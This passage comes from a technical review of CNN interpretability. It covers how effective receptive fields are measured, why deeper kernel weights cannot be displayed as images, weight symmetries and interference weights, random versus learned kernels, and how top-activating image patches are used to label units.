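| pool1 | 19 | 18 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
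| pool2 | 67 | 55 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 76 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 92 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 118 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

The measured width of the receptive field is close to the theoretical width at pool1, but only slightly more than a third of it at pool5. A central square 72 pixels wide covers only 14% of a pool5 patch cropped to the theoretical field, so most of what the patch shows has little effect on the unit.

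From pool2 onwards, the measured widths are about two thirds of those from path counting, possibly because trained kernels concentrate their weights on fewer positions than the calculation assumes. Part of the gap could also come from different definitions of where a field ends, so the trend down the columns is more reliable than the exact ratio.

Both networks have nearly the same average sizes even though they learned different tasks, which suggests that the architecture largely determines the average. Individual units vary much more than the averages do. The ±20 at pool5 is presumably a standard deviation across units, so widths of 50 and 90 pixels would both be ordinary in that layer.

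### Mapping units with bars

Physiologists cannot backpropagate through a brain, so they often map receptive fields with simple shapes such as bars. Fu tested this method on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, where the results can be checked against the network itself.

To make the reference maps, Fu searched 50,000 photographs for the 100 patches that excited each unit most and the 100 that suppressed it most. Fu then used guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient calculation that discards negative values at each ReLU, to find which pixels of each patch mattered. Fu averaged the results and compared the averages with maps made from black and white bars.

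In AlexNet's second layer, the two methods agreed fairly well on where the excitatory part of a field lay. The horizontal positions they gave had a correlation of 0.81 among units whose maps were close enough to a Gaussian to have a clear centre. Both this correlation and the overlap between the maps fell quickly in deeper layers. VGG-16 showed a similar decline. In ResNet-18, the agreement went up and down from layer to layer. Fu suspects this has to do with the skip connections but could not explain it.

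The falling correlation slightly exaggerates the problem, because nearly all the reference fields in deeper layers lie close to the centre, which leaves little variation in position for the bar maps to match. But the bar maps placed many of these centred fields well off to one side, which is an error by any measure.

Bars work poorly for mapping the receptive fields of deeper units because they barely excite those units, and a map of weak responses can easily show the wrong region. In AlexNet, no unit responded more strongly to any bar than to the photograph that excited it most. For most units, the best black and white bar produced less than half the average response to the top ten photographs. Many bar maps were blank because no bar raised the unit's output above zero.

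Some units were hard to map partly because of colour. One third-layer unit responds to magenta spots, and mapping it with black and white bars put its receptive field in the wrong place. Using magenta bars fixed this. However, coloured bars did not change the overall decline, and a unit's sensitivity to colour did not predict how well it could be mapped with bars. Fu concludes that deeper units probably need combinations of shape, texture and colour.

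The comparison depends on the accuracy of the reference maps, so Fu also made maps with random-noise occluders, which correlated almost perfectly with the maps from guided backpropagation. But Fu warns elsewhere in the thesis that such correlations are misleadingly high when most of both maps is close to zero, and that applies here too. Discarding negative gradients may also make fields look smaller than they are. The reference maps are probably reliable for a field's location but less so for its size.

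### Networks with large kernels

If the effective field grows with k√n, a few large kernels should widen it more than many small ones. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, built a network called RepLKNet to make use of this. Each large kernel is applied to only one feature map, and separate 1 × 1 convolutions combine the maps, so going from 3 × 3 kernels to kernels of up to 31 × 31 added just 10.4% to the parameters and 18.6% to the computation.

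To compare effective receptive fields, Ding and colleagues enlarged 50 ImageNet photographs to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and scored how much each pixel contributed to the central point of the last feature map. They found the smallest central rectangle that held a given share of the total contribution. The largest kernels in RepLKNet-13 and RepLKNet-31 are 13 × 13 and 31 × 31.

| Network | Area holding 20% | Area holding 50% | Area holding 99% |
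|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet-13 | 11.2% | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 16.3% | 43.2% | 98.6% |

Half of the total contribution in ResNet-101 comes from a square about 183 pixels wide, compared with 673 pixels in RepLKNet-31. Ding and colleagues note that a 7 × 7 kernel can be rewritten as three 3 × 3 kernels if the layers have enough channels. Small kernels could therefore spread contributions evenly over a wide field, but trained ResNets do not seem to learn to do this.

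They also conclude that extra layers do little to enlarge the field, but their figures only partly support this. ResNet-152 has about 1.5 times as many layers as ResNet-101, so if the field's width grew as √n, its area would be about 1.5 times as large. The area holding 99% of the contribution grew by that much, but the area holding 50% grew by only about a fifth, so the additional layers mostly gave a little more weight to pixels far from the centre.

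Later work has found other ways to change the effective field. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) describes long, thin kernels that widened the effective field of ConvNeXt, a network with 7 × 7 kernels, but stretched it along the horizontal and vertical axes. Adding other components made the field round again. *FFNet* (2024) reports a wider effective field than ConvNeXt's with the same kernel size. Kernel size alone therefore does not predict the effective field of a trained network.

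A wider field does not always make a network more accurate. RepLKNet's accuracy on ImageNet stopped improving once its kernels reached 13 × 13. Larger kernels still helped with segmentation, where the network labels every pixel and the surroundings are more informative. *PeLK* (2024) tested kernels of up to 151 × 151. On images 224 pixels wide, accuracy was 81.6% with kernels of up to 51 × 51 or 101 × 101, and 81.2% with kernels of up to 151 × 151.

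Wang and Xi (2025) argue in *UniConvNet* that the shape of the receptive field matters as well as its size. They observe that in large-kernel networks, influence no longer declines smoothly from the centre, and pixels at very different distances have similar influence. In their design, kernels of 7, 9 and 11 reached 82.7% on ImageNet, while kernels of 27, 29 and 31 reached 81.8% with almost the same number of parameters.

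This comparison does not isolate the effect of the shape. Most of the network's layers work on feature maps only 14 positions wide, so much of a 31-wide kernel lies over padding, and the wasted weights could explain the lower accuracy equally well. The measurements do show that a small, centred effective field is typical of networks with small kernels, not of convolutional networks in general. In RepLKNet-31, pixels almost anywhere in the image can have a noticeable effect.

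### What the measurements can miss

A derivative measures how sensitive a unit is to a small change in a pixel, which is different from how much the pixel contributes to the output. When the toy edge kernel lies over a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, the derivative for the left pixel is −1, so brightening that pixel would lower the output. But the pixel is black, so its contribution to the current output is −1 × 0 = 0.

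Max pooling can make both gradients and occlusion tests misleading. Suppose a pooling window contains the values 3.0 and 2.9, which come from two separate groups of pixels. The gradient passes only through the 3.0, so the pixels behind the 2.9 appear to have no influence. Covering the first group lowers the pooled value by only 0.1, to 2.9, and covering the second changes nothing. Each group therefore looks unimportant when covered alone, but covering both removes the response. Such redundancy is common in photographs, for example when several wheels or windows appear in the same receptive field.

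Effective fields also depend on the image. In the grain growth networks, Lan and colleagues found a narrow strip of influential pixels when the chosen point lay on a boundary between two grains, and a broader patch when it lay where several grains met. For points inside a grain, the maps were nearly identical. The average of all these maps may not match the shape of any one of them.

Averaging could also explain some of the centred blobs in Fu's maps of deeper layers. If a unit responds to an eye that appears slightly to the left in one patch and slightly to the right in another, the average of 100 patches will be a smooth blob in the middle, even if each individual map shows a smaller region away from the centre. The occlusion maps in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* have the same limitation. They also cover only images to which the unit responds strongly, so they don't show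 which pixels matter when the response is moderate or weak.

The size of a field also depends on the cut-off, which researchers choose by convention. In their derivation, Luo and colleagues take one standard deviation as roughly the radius. In their experiments, they aim for two standard deviations and count every pixel whose value is above 4.55% of the central one, but a Gaussian falls to that level only at about 2.5 standard deviations. Fu counts pixels above half the maximum when measuring how much two maps overlap. For the 80-layer network with a σ of 7.3 pixels, the field would be 17 pixels wide by Fu's cut-off, 29 within two standard deviations and 36 by the 4.55% rule. In ResNet-101, the square that holds 99% of the contribution is more than two and a half times as wide as the one that holds 50%. Sizes from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the cut-offs match.

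An occlusion map extends further than the pixels that matter because the occluder has its own width. For example, an 11 × 11 patch centred five pixels outside a unit's field still covers the field's edge. This blurring is serious for a pool1 unit with a 19-pixel field and fairly minor for a pool5 unit. Fu scaled the occluder to a tenth of the field's theoretical width, which keeps the relative blurring constant but gives coarser maps in deeper layers.

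The texture of the patch matters too. Random pixels contain a lot of fine detail, so a unit that responds to fine texture may hardly react when noise replaces that texture. If a unit responds most to a blank area, the noise can lower its output by adding detail, even though there was no feature to hide. Fu recorded the size of each change without its sign because a drop can come from either hiding a feature or adding detail. The occlusion maps therefore do not distinguish regions that raise a unit's output from regions that lower it.

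## Why deeper weights cannot be read as pictures

Gradients and occlusion show which pixels affect a unit, but not which pattern in those pixels raises its output. The weights fully determine that pattern. In the first layer, a researcher can see it by displaying the weights as an image. This doesn't work from the second layer on, for several reasons.

### First-layer kernels as templates

Write w for the list of a first-layer kernel's weights and x for the list of pixel values underneath. Before the bias and the ReLU, the unit's value is

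w · x = |w| |x| cos θ,

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two lists (the square roots of their sums of squares) and θ is the angle between them. Among patches of equal length, the sum is largest when θ is zero, which means that the patch is a scaled copy of the kernel. A first-layer kernel is therefore a picture of its own best input, as Fu points out.

The edge kernel from the toy network, with −1, 0, 1 in each of its three rows, has a length of √6. A patch identical to the kernel gives a response of 6. A patch of the same length with all its brightness in the right-hand column gives 3√2, or about 4.2, and an evenly lit patch gives 0. Pixels cannot be darker than black, so programs that display kernels shift the values to make a weight of zero mid-grey. The shift is harmless for this kernel because its weights sum to zero, so adding the same grey to every pixel leaves the response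 unchanged.

AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels of 11 × 11 × 3 weights. Each can be displayed as a colour picture 11 pixels wide, and these pictures can be quite informative. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network on two graphics processors, with half of the kernels on each. The pictures show that one half became mostly colourful kernels and the other half mostly colourless edge detectors. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes an AlexNet trained without labels, whose first-layer pictures show mostly colour. When the researchers applied an edge filter to the photographs before training, the pictures showed edge detectors instead.

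Together with the bias and the ReLU, a picture of a first-layer unit's weights determines the unit's response to every possible patch. This includes which patches excite the unit most and how its responses vary across images. The only open question is how later layers use its output.

There is one small exception. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that adding a pattern to the input weights doesn't change the network's behaviour on its data if the data never vary along that pattern. For example, if the corners of every training image were black, the weights on those corners could take any value. Small patches of photographs vary in nearly every direction, so this probably matters little for AlexNet's first layer.

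### Inputs without a colour

A unit in AlexNet's third layer has a kernel of 2,304 weights (3 × 3 × 256). A screen has only three colour channels, so it cannot show the kernel as a single colour picture, but one could display the 256 slices side by side as tiny grey pictures.

In a greyscale picture of a third-layer unit's weights, each shade would represent a weight on a second-layer unit's output, not on a pixel. Slice 17 contains the nine numbers that multiply the output of second-layer unit 17 at nine neighbouring positions. A large weight in its top left corner means that the third-layer unit's output rises when unit 17 is active up and to the left. Without knowing what unit 17 responds to, a reader can't tell what this means in terms of pixels. For this reason, Chris Olah puts understanding the units before understanding the weights that connect them in the slides *An Introduction to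 Circuits in CNNs* (2020).

The argument for reading first-layer kernels as templates is also weaker for deeper layers. The formula for w · x still holds, where x is now the outputs of the layer below, so the best input is again a copy of the kernel. But that input may be impossible to produce from any image. ReLU outputs are never negative, while about half of a typical kernel's weights are. Some outputs also can't occur together. In the toy network, the two units for opposite edges are never both above zero at the same position, so no image can match a later kernel that gives each of them a weight of 1 at one position.

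### Order and scale

A deeper filter has one slice for each unit in the previous layer, and the order of these slices is arbitrary. Swapping units 17 and 18, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of 256 units has 256! equivalent orders. In the first layer, the slices correspond to red, green and blue, and neighbouring pixels are neighbours in the scene. Slices 17 and 18 of a deeper filter have no such relation, so a picture that placed them side by side would show patterns created by the numbering.

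The size of the weights is also partly arbitrary. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), and the same holds for max pooling. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 therefore multiplies its output by 10, and dividing the next layer's weights for that output by 10 cancels the change. *Path-SGD* (2015) introduced a training method that changes the network in the same way regardless of how its units are scaled.

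Comparing a deeper unit's weights requires knowing the typical outputs they multiply. Suppose a third-layer unit has a weight of 0.2 for unit A and 0.05 for unit B. If A's output averages 3 and B's averages 40, their average contributions are 0.6 and 2.0, so B contributes more even though A's weight is four times as large. Rescaling A by 10 raises its average output to 30 and lowers its weight to 0.02, which is now smaller than B's, but both contributions stay the same and the network computes exactly what it did before.

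Batch normalisation, which ResNets use after each convolution, makes the scale of a kernel irrelevant in another way. It subtracts a unit's average output over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling the incoming weights doubles the output, the average and the standard deviation, so the normalised output stays the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and other changes that leave a network's function unchanged.

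Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that reordering and positive rescaling are the only smooth ("quasianalytic") maps that preserve the network's function for every possible setting of the weights. Their theorem covers convolutional networks and ResNets. Particular networks allow other changes, and *Not all solutions are created equal* gives two that add units. One inserts a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so its kernel could be clearly structured even though the unit does nothing. The other duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, so each copy looks half as important as the original.

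Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights that many researchers use in training, partly limits this freedom. Suppose the squares of a unit's incoming weights sum to 100 and those of its outgoing weights sum to 1, for a total of 101. Dividing the incoming weights by √10 and multiplying the outgoing ones by √10 makes each sum 10. The total is then 20, the smallest that such rescaling can give. Deng and colleagues note that weight decay balances incoming and outgoing weights in this way. Raw weight sizes in a trained network are therefore less arbitrary than the symmetry allows, but it is still unsafe to compare them without considering the outputs.

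Rescaling does not change the sign of a weight, because the scaling factor must be positive. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, a positive weight can only raise the next unit's value before its ReLU, and a negative weight can only lower it. The nine weights within a slice can also be compared with each other, since rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor.

Zhao and colleagues show that in a linear network, which has no ReLUs, any invertible mixture of a layer's units would work equally well, because the next layer could undo the mixing. ReLUs greatly restrict this freedom, which is why individual units are worth studying at all. But ReLUs also prevent a deeper unit from being represented by a single picture in pixels.

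### Filters that change with the image

Let a and b be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels. One unit computes ReLU(a − b), another computes ReLU(b − a), and a third unit in the next layer adds them:

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = |a − b|.

| a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | Sum | Effective weights on a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1, −1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1, 1 |

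The third unit responds to an edge of either polarity and outputs zero when the two pixels match. For any one image, its output is a weighted sum of the pixels. The last column gives the weights, which change sign when the edge reverses. Removing the ReLUs would give one set of weights for all images, but (a − b) + (b − a) = 0, so the picture would be blank. Averaging the weights in the table's two rows also gives zeros.

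The same happens in deeper networks on a larger scale. An image determines which ReLUs are active and which value each max-pooling window passes on. With those fixed, every unit's output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The weights are the derivatives that Luo and colleagues used to measure receptive fields. They can be displayed as a picture, but a unit's picture can change from one image to the next, and the same pixel can have a positive weight in one picture and a negative weight in another.

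Fu found that unit 132 in AlexNet's second layer produces nearly the same feature map for a square and its reversed-contrast copy. Adding the outputs of the two first-layer units after the ReLU is enough to make it insensitive to contrast reversal. Its own weights are negative to the left of the edge and positive to the right, so it also responds more strongly to edges on the left side of an object. If a researcher drew this part of the unit by adding the two first-layer kernels, the opposite edges would largely cancel.

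Researchers often get a single picture from *expanded weights*, the product of the weights of several successive layers, with nonlinear steps either ignored or replaced by linear ones. They compute these weights by running backpropagation through a copy of the network with the nonlinear steps replaced.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this problem in InceptionV1. One layer contains high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Boundary detectors in the next layer combine several of these and respond to the transition in either direction. A second-layer unit that responds to fine detail strongly excites some of the high-low frequency detectors at positions on one side of the boundary, and others at positions on the opposite side, where the first group has negative weights. These positive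 and negative contributions cancel in the expanded weights from that unit to a boundary detector, as in the |a − b| example. Fine detail therefore appears to have no effect in the picture, even though it raises or lowers the output depending on what lies next to it.

Max pooling causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose the edge row −1, 0, 1 is followed by max pooling over two neighbouring positions. Depending on the image, the weights on four pixels are either −1, 0, 1, 0 or 0, −1, 0, 1. Replacing the maximum with an average gives −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, which looks like a wide, soft edge, although the unit responds to a sharp edge at either of two positions. A blurred patch in a picture of expanded weights can therefore mean either that the unit responds to blurred patterns or that it responds to a sharp pattern at more than one position.

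Voss and colleagues suggest several ways around the cancellation. One can find the largest influence that an earlier unit could have on a later one, take the derivatives for one chosen image, or collect derivatives over many images and sort them into typical cases. None of these methods produces a single picture for each unit, and the last two need images as well as weights.

### Too many weights

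AlexNet's first layer has 34,848 weights, not counting biases, and its third has 884,736. These are too many to inspect one by one, so researchers usually look at the largest. Voss and colleagues do this too, but they warn that a long tail of small weights remains and say they do not know how much of a unit's behaviour depends on the small weights.

The weights alone cannot show whether a unit's few large weights matter more than its many small ones. Suppose a unit has ten weights of 1 and a thousand weights of 0.05, and every input is equal to 1. The large weights add 10. If all the small ones are positive, they add 50. If their signs are random, they typically add or subtract only about 1.6. Which case a real unit is closer to depends on the signs of its small weights and on which inputs tend to be active together, and the latter depends on the images.

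Recent work on language models has found that large weights can also be misleading. When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the features have to share dimensions, which creates weights between unrelated features, called interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained very small networks to copy a known calculation, in one case with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The note describes its results as very preliminary.

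In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found such weights in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out its weights to get direct connections between words, features and predictions, much like expanded weights. For the text fragment "IN", the largest such connection favoured "utions" as the continuation. That sequence never occurs in the training text, so the connection made the prediction worse whenever it had an effect.

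They also measured how much each connection changed the model's output. Removing the 70% with the least effect increased the prediction error by only 0.01 nats. Choosing which connections to remove by the size of their weights increased the error far more. Weight size was still sometimes a good guide. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters.

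These experiments used words and a different architecture, so they do not show how common interference is in image networks. But the same cause could easily occur there, since many units in image networks respond to several unrelated things. It is therefore risky to assume that a large weight in an image network must have a purpose.

Voss and colleagues hoped that networks with few non-zero weights would be easier to read. Turner and colleagues describe later tests of this idea in language models. Gao and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero and found smaller, more interpretable circuits, though the models were somewhat less capable. Drori repeated the experiment and found that even small, easy-to-follow circuits can misrepresent what the model computes, so interpretations of the weights still have to be checked against the model's behaviour.

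### Random kernels and recurring kernels

Two lines of research raise the question of how much the spatial pattern in a kernel matters, which is more basic than whether deeper kernels can be deciphered.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze all kernels larger than 1 × 1 at their random starting values and trained only the rest of each network, including the 1 × 1 convolutions that mix feature maps. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 and several similar networks lost between 3.21 and 8.19 percentage points of accuracy, while ResNet-18 lost 35.34 points.

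The difference arises because ResNet-50 has a 1 × 1 convolution after each 3 × 3 convolution, and ResNet-18 does not. If there is no nonlinearity between them, a set of kernels followed by a 1 × 1 convolution is equivalent to a single layer whose kernels are weighted sums of that set. A 3 × 3 slice has nine weights, so nine random slices are almost always enough to produce any other slice as a weighted sum. A full kernel with 64 slices has 576 weights, so producing any such kernel takes 576 random kernels.

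To test this explanation, Gavrikov and Keuper added 1 × 1 convolutions directly after the random kernels of a ResNet-18 variant and then increased the number of random kernels:

| ResNet-18 variant on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All weights learned | 72.60% |
| Random kernels, no added mixing | 37.85% |
| Random kernels with mixing | 61.28% |
| 8 times as many random kernels, with mixing | 71.30% |
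| 64 times as many random kernels, with mixing | 72.46% |

Spatial patterns still matter in this experiment. The mixing layer combines the random 3 × 3 kernels into kernels with useful patterns. These patterns exist only in the product of the two layers, so someone who displayed only the 3 × 3 kernels would see pure noise, even though the network works about as well as a fully trained one. Standard networks usually have a normalisation step and a ReLU between the two layers, so the pair is only approximately equivalent to a single layer with the combined kernels.

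Larger kernels benefit more from learning. In tests with kernels up to 9 × 9, the learned ones varied mostly near their centres, while mixtures of random kernels varied evenly across their width and never became as sharp. The learned kernels' concentration near the centre fits the measurements of AlexNet, where effective receptive fields were smaller than path counting predicts.

Depthwise convolutions seem to be an exception. Each depthwise kernel, such as those in RepLKNet, applies to a single feature map, so it has only one slice and can be shown as a small grey picture at any depth. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) compared more than a million trained 7 × 7 depthwise kernels and a similar number of 5 × 5 ones. They trained a small network to compress each kernel to a single number and reconstruct it, then labelled the recurring patterns by eye. They found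 about ten patterns: bright or dark spots with a contrasting surround, crosses, and shapes resembling edge and line detectors. These appeared in every layer, including the last.

A 7 × 7 kernel counted as classified if it was within a cosine distance of 0.3 of a reconstructed pattern, which is an angle of up to about 46 degrees. A kernel this close can still look different from the pattern, but a random kernel with 49 weights would almost never come so close. By this measure, the patterns covered 97% of the kernels in a small ConvNeXt V2 network, 81% in HorNet and 57% in ConvMixer.

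The paper also shows random samples of ordinary kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which have no visible structure. The contrast is somewhat weaker than these samples suggest. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) reports that ordinary kernels often contain one or more prominent slices that resemble blur filters, among many that do not, so a random sample of slices would mostly miss them. Structure can also be spread across slices and appear only when they are combined.

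Readable depthwise kernels give little information about what a unit encodes. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025) took depthwise kernels from a ConvNeXt trained on man-made objects, froze them, and trained the rest of a new network on natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as without the transfer. It was 86.2% when the researchers shuffled the kernels randomly across layers, and 86.9% when they reused the kernels of the first three layers throughout the network.

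Other experiments reduce the variety of kernels further. *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought* (2024) reports that a network with only eight different depthwise kernels loses minimal accuracy on ImageNet. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025), idealised kernels derived from Gaussian curves worked almost as well as learned ones.

These tests suggest that depthwise kernels are general-purpose, but they do not show that one could shuffle the kernels of a finished network, because the remaining weights were free to adapt during training. An edge kernel applied to a map of brightness marks where the brightness changes, and the same kernel applied to a map of fur texture marks where the fur begins. The kernel looks the same in both cases, but what the unit responds to depends on the feature map underneath and on the 1 × 1 weights that produced it, which have no spatial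 layout to display.

The two lines of research are closer than they first appear, because deep units differ mainly in how the network mixes feature maps, whether the spatial kernels are random or tidy.

### What researchers can still learn from weights

The simplest way to draw a second-layer unit is to add up the first-layer kernels, each multiplied by its second-layer weight. In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Honglak Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2008) did this for a two-layer network trained without labels on patches of photographs 14 pixels wide. The pictures showed long contours, corners and junctions. Lee et al. then tested the units with pairs of lines at different angles. In the examples they show, each unit responded most when the lines matched the first-layer kernels with the largest weights, so the pictures predicted how these units behaved.

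Training penalised frequent activity, most second-layer weights ended up close to zero, and there was no pooling between the layers, all of which made it easier to picture a second-layer unit as a weighted sum of first-layer filters. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009) extended the approach to a third layer, where the pictures looked like whole objects. However, that network used a form of max pooling, which a weighted sum leaves out.

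For a standard network, Voss and colleagues recommend using non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the slices of a kernel to three. This method approximates the many slices with a few groups of input units that share a spatial pattern, and the three groups can then be shown in red, green and blue. The resulting pictures of InceptionV1 kernels show clear spatial structure that is often hard to see in separate slices. Pictures made this way also showed that, in networks that end with global average pooling, the kernels of the last few layers consist of horizontal bands.

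The colours in these pictures stand for groups of units and are unrelated to colours in the image. Some groups are easy to interpret. For example, six high-low frequency detectors combine just two groups in different arrangements, one of units for fine detail and one of units for coarse detail. But for a boundary detector, the basic method puts detectors for both directions of change into one group, which makes the group hard to interpret.

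To interpret the weights, Voss and colleagues label each input unit with a synthetic image made to excite it strongly, which they compare to naming the variables in a program that lacks names. A slice of weights then shows where in the kernel each labelled input raises or lowers the output. One InceptionV1 unit that responds to cars has positive weights for window detectors in the upper part of its kernel and for wheel detectors in the lower part. This description is much more specific than "responds to cars", and a researcher could test it by showing the unit an upside-down image of a car.

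Interpreting a deeper unit from its weights depends on accurate labels for its input units. If the "wheel" unit also responds to plates and coat buttons, weights that seemed to define a car detector define something less specific. Those labels come from studying how the input units respond to images, so evidence from weights is not independent of evidence from images.

Expanded weights, which are found by multiplying weights through adjacent layers, work well when few of the products cancel out. In InceptionV1, one unit's largest weights connect it to five units that separate black-and-white areas from coloured ones. Each connection reveals little by itself, but expanding the weights through one more layer shows that the unit responds when colour is absent from the centre of its receptive field. Expansion also helps with bottleneck layers, which compress many feature maps into a few to save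 computation. Units in these layers often respond to several unrelated things, so it is easier to skip them and read the expanded weights between the wider layers on either side.

The most demanding test of an interpretation is to rebuild the unit from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how InceptionV1 combines line and edge detectors into a family of units that respond to curves. They then used the same ideas to set the weights of a new network by hand, without training. On synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-made units approximated the responses of the trained ones.

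This test is better evidence than any picture of a kernel, because an explanation that left out something essential would probably fail it. However, the test covers only the response to curves and does not by itself rule out that the trained units also respond to other things in photographs. Curves are also a relatively easy case to explain. As *Curve Detectors* (2020) notes, they are a modest step beyond the edge filters of the first layer, and their inputs are lines and edges that are fairly easy to name. A unit that responds to dog faces depends on many more layers, and the units that feed it are hard to describe.

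## What the strongest-responding image patches show

Researchers label the inputs of a deeper unit by studying how those inputs respond to images. They usually search a dataset for a unit's *top patches*, the image regions that activate it most strongly, and look for what the patches have in common. This method works at any depth, and one pass through the dataset finds the top patches for every unit in the network.

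### From a dataset to nine patches

Take a unit in conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Run every photograph through the network and save the unit's feature map, which has 13 × 13 = 169 values.
2. Keep the largest value in each map, along with its position.
3. Rank the photographs by that value and keep the first nine.
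4. Crop each photograph to the unit's theoretical receptive field at that position. The total padding is 64 pixels and the total stride is 16, so the crop runs from pixel 32 to pixel 194 for a central position. For a corner position it runs from −64 to 98, and more than a third of its width is padding.
5. If the effective receptive field is known, mask the pixels outside it.

Keeping only one value per photograph prevents a single picture of a picket fence from filling all nine places with nearly identical crops. It also discards any second strong response in the same photograph, even if different content caused it. Selecting the top nine then excludes the other 49,991 photographs, including all those with moderate, zero or negative responses.

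Cropping an image to a unit's theoretical receptive field keeps many pixels outside its effective receptive field. A mask removes most of these pixels, but researchers usually average the mask over many photographs, so it can hide the part that mattered in a particular photograph.

Some researchers rank photographs by the average of the feature map instead of its peak. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranks 50,000 photographs this way for each unit. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) then receives the top 20, with heat maps of the unit's activity, and judges whether a single visual feature explains them all. Averaging can change the ranking completely. For example, a map with 10 at one position and 0 at the other 168 averages 0.06, while a map with 1 everywhere averages 1. Ranking by the average therefore favours textures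 and backgrounds that fill the frame over small details that the peak can pick out.

Both rankings also favour vivid images. For a first-layer unit without a bias, doubling every pixel value doubles the response, so a faint patch that matches the kernel perfectly can rank below a vivid one that matches it poorly. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the monkey visual system, avoids this by giving all images the same overall strength within the receptive field before ranking them.

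### Early studies

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) published the top nine patches from the ImageNet validation set for each of a random selection of units in layers 2 to 5 of a network much like AlexNet. Next to each patch they placed a projection, a picture of the structures in the patch that had excited the unit.

To make a projection, they set all values in the layer to zero except the one under study and ran the network's operations backwards. Max pooling does not preserve the position of the largest value, so they recorded these positions during the forward pass and used them to put each value back in place. At each layer they also set negative values to zero and applied flipped versions of the same kernels. The result at the input layer resembles a piece of the original photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the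 value under study stand out.

The patches became more complex with depth. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and units in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, or to text. Layer 4 had units for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had units for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in varied poses. The nine patches for one layer 5 unit had little in common. The unit's projections showed only the grass in the background, which was easy to overlook in the patches alone.

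The projections reuse the positions of the maxima from the photograph, so they are not fully independent evidence. Some of a projection's resemblance to a dog's face comes from the photograph and would be there even if the unit responded to something simpler. Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections by sliding a grey square over three test photographs. The unit's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that the projection showed, which supports the projections, though only for three examples. The strongest response in a layer is not always the one that matters most for the output. In one of the three photographs, the most active unit in layer 5 responded to lettering on a car, while the score for the correct category depended mostly on the wheel.

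Zeiler and Fergus also used their visualizations to improve AlexNet. Projections from its second layer showed artefacts of the large stride in the first, so they reduced that stride from 4 to 2 and the first-layer kernels from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7. The new network was more accurate.

In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick and colleagues treated each unit as an object detector and left out the projections. They started with about 10 million regions that another program had proposed as places that might contain objects. They stretched each region to the network's input size, ranked the regions by the response of one pool5 unit, removed near-duplicates and displayed the top 16. They did not average the regions, so that different kinds of content would stay visible.

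Girshick and colleagues printed the patches for six of the 256 units as a representative sample. Some units responded to familiar concepts, such as people or text, and others to red blobs or shiny reflections. One responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, an early example of unrelated themes in one unit's patches. They concluded that the layer combines a small number of units tuned to object classes with many that jointly represent shape, texture, colour and material.

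In both studies, the researchers interpreted the patches themselves. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, which measured receptive fields with small occluders, instead used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each unit, the workers saw the 60 photographs with the strongest responses, masked to show only the regions that excited the unit. They named a common theme, marked the photographs that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. They also had to reject three planted photographs with strongly negative scores before they could submit their answers.

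*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* defines a unit's precision as the percentage of photographs that fit its theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Among these, units for simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and units for objects and scenes were more common in the later ones. The network trained on scene categories had more object units than the one trained on object categories, although it was trained without labels for the objects in the scenes.

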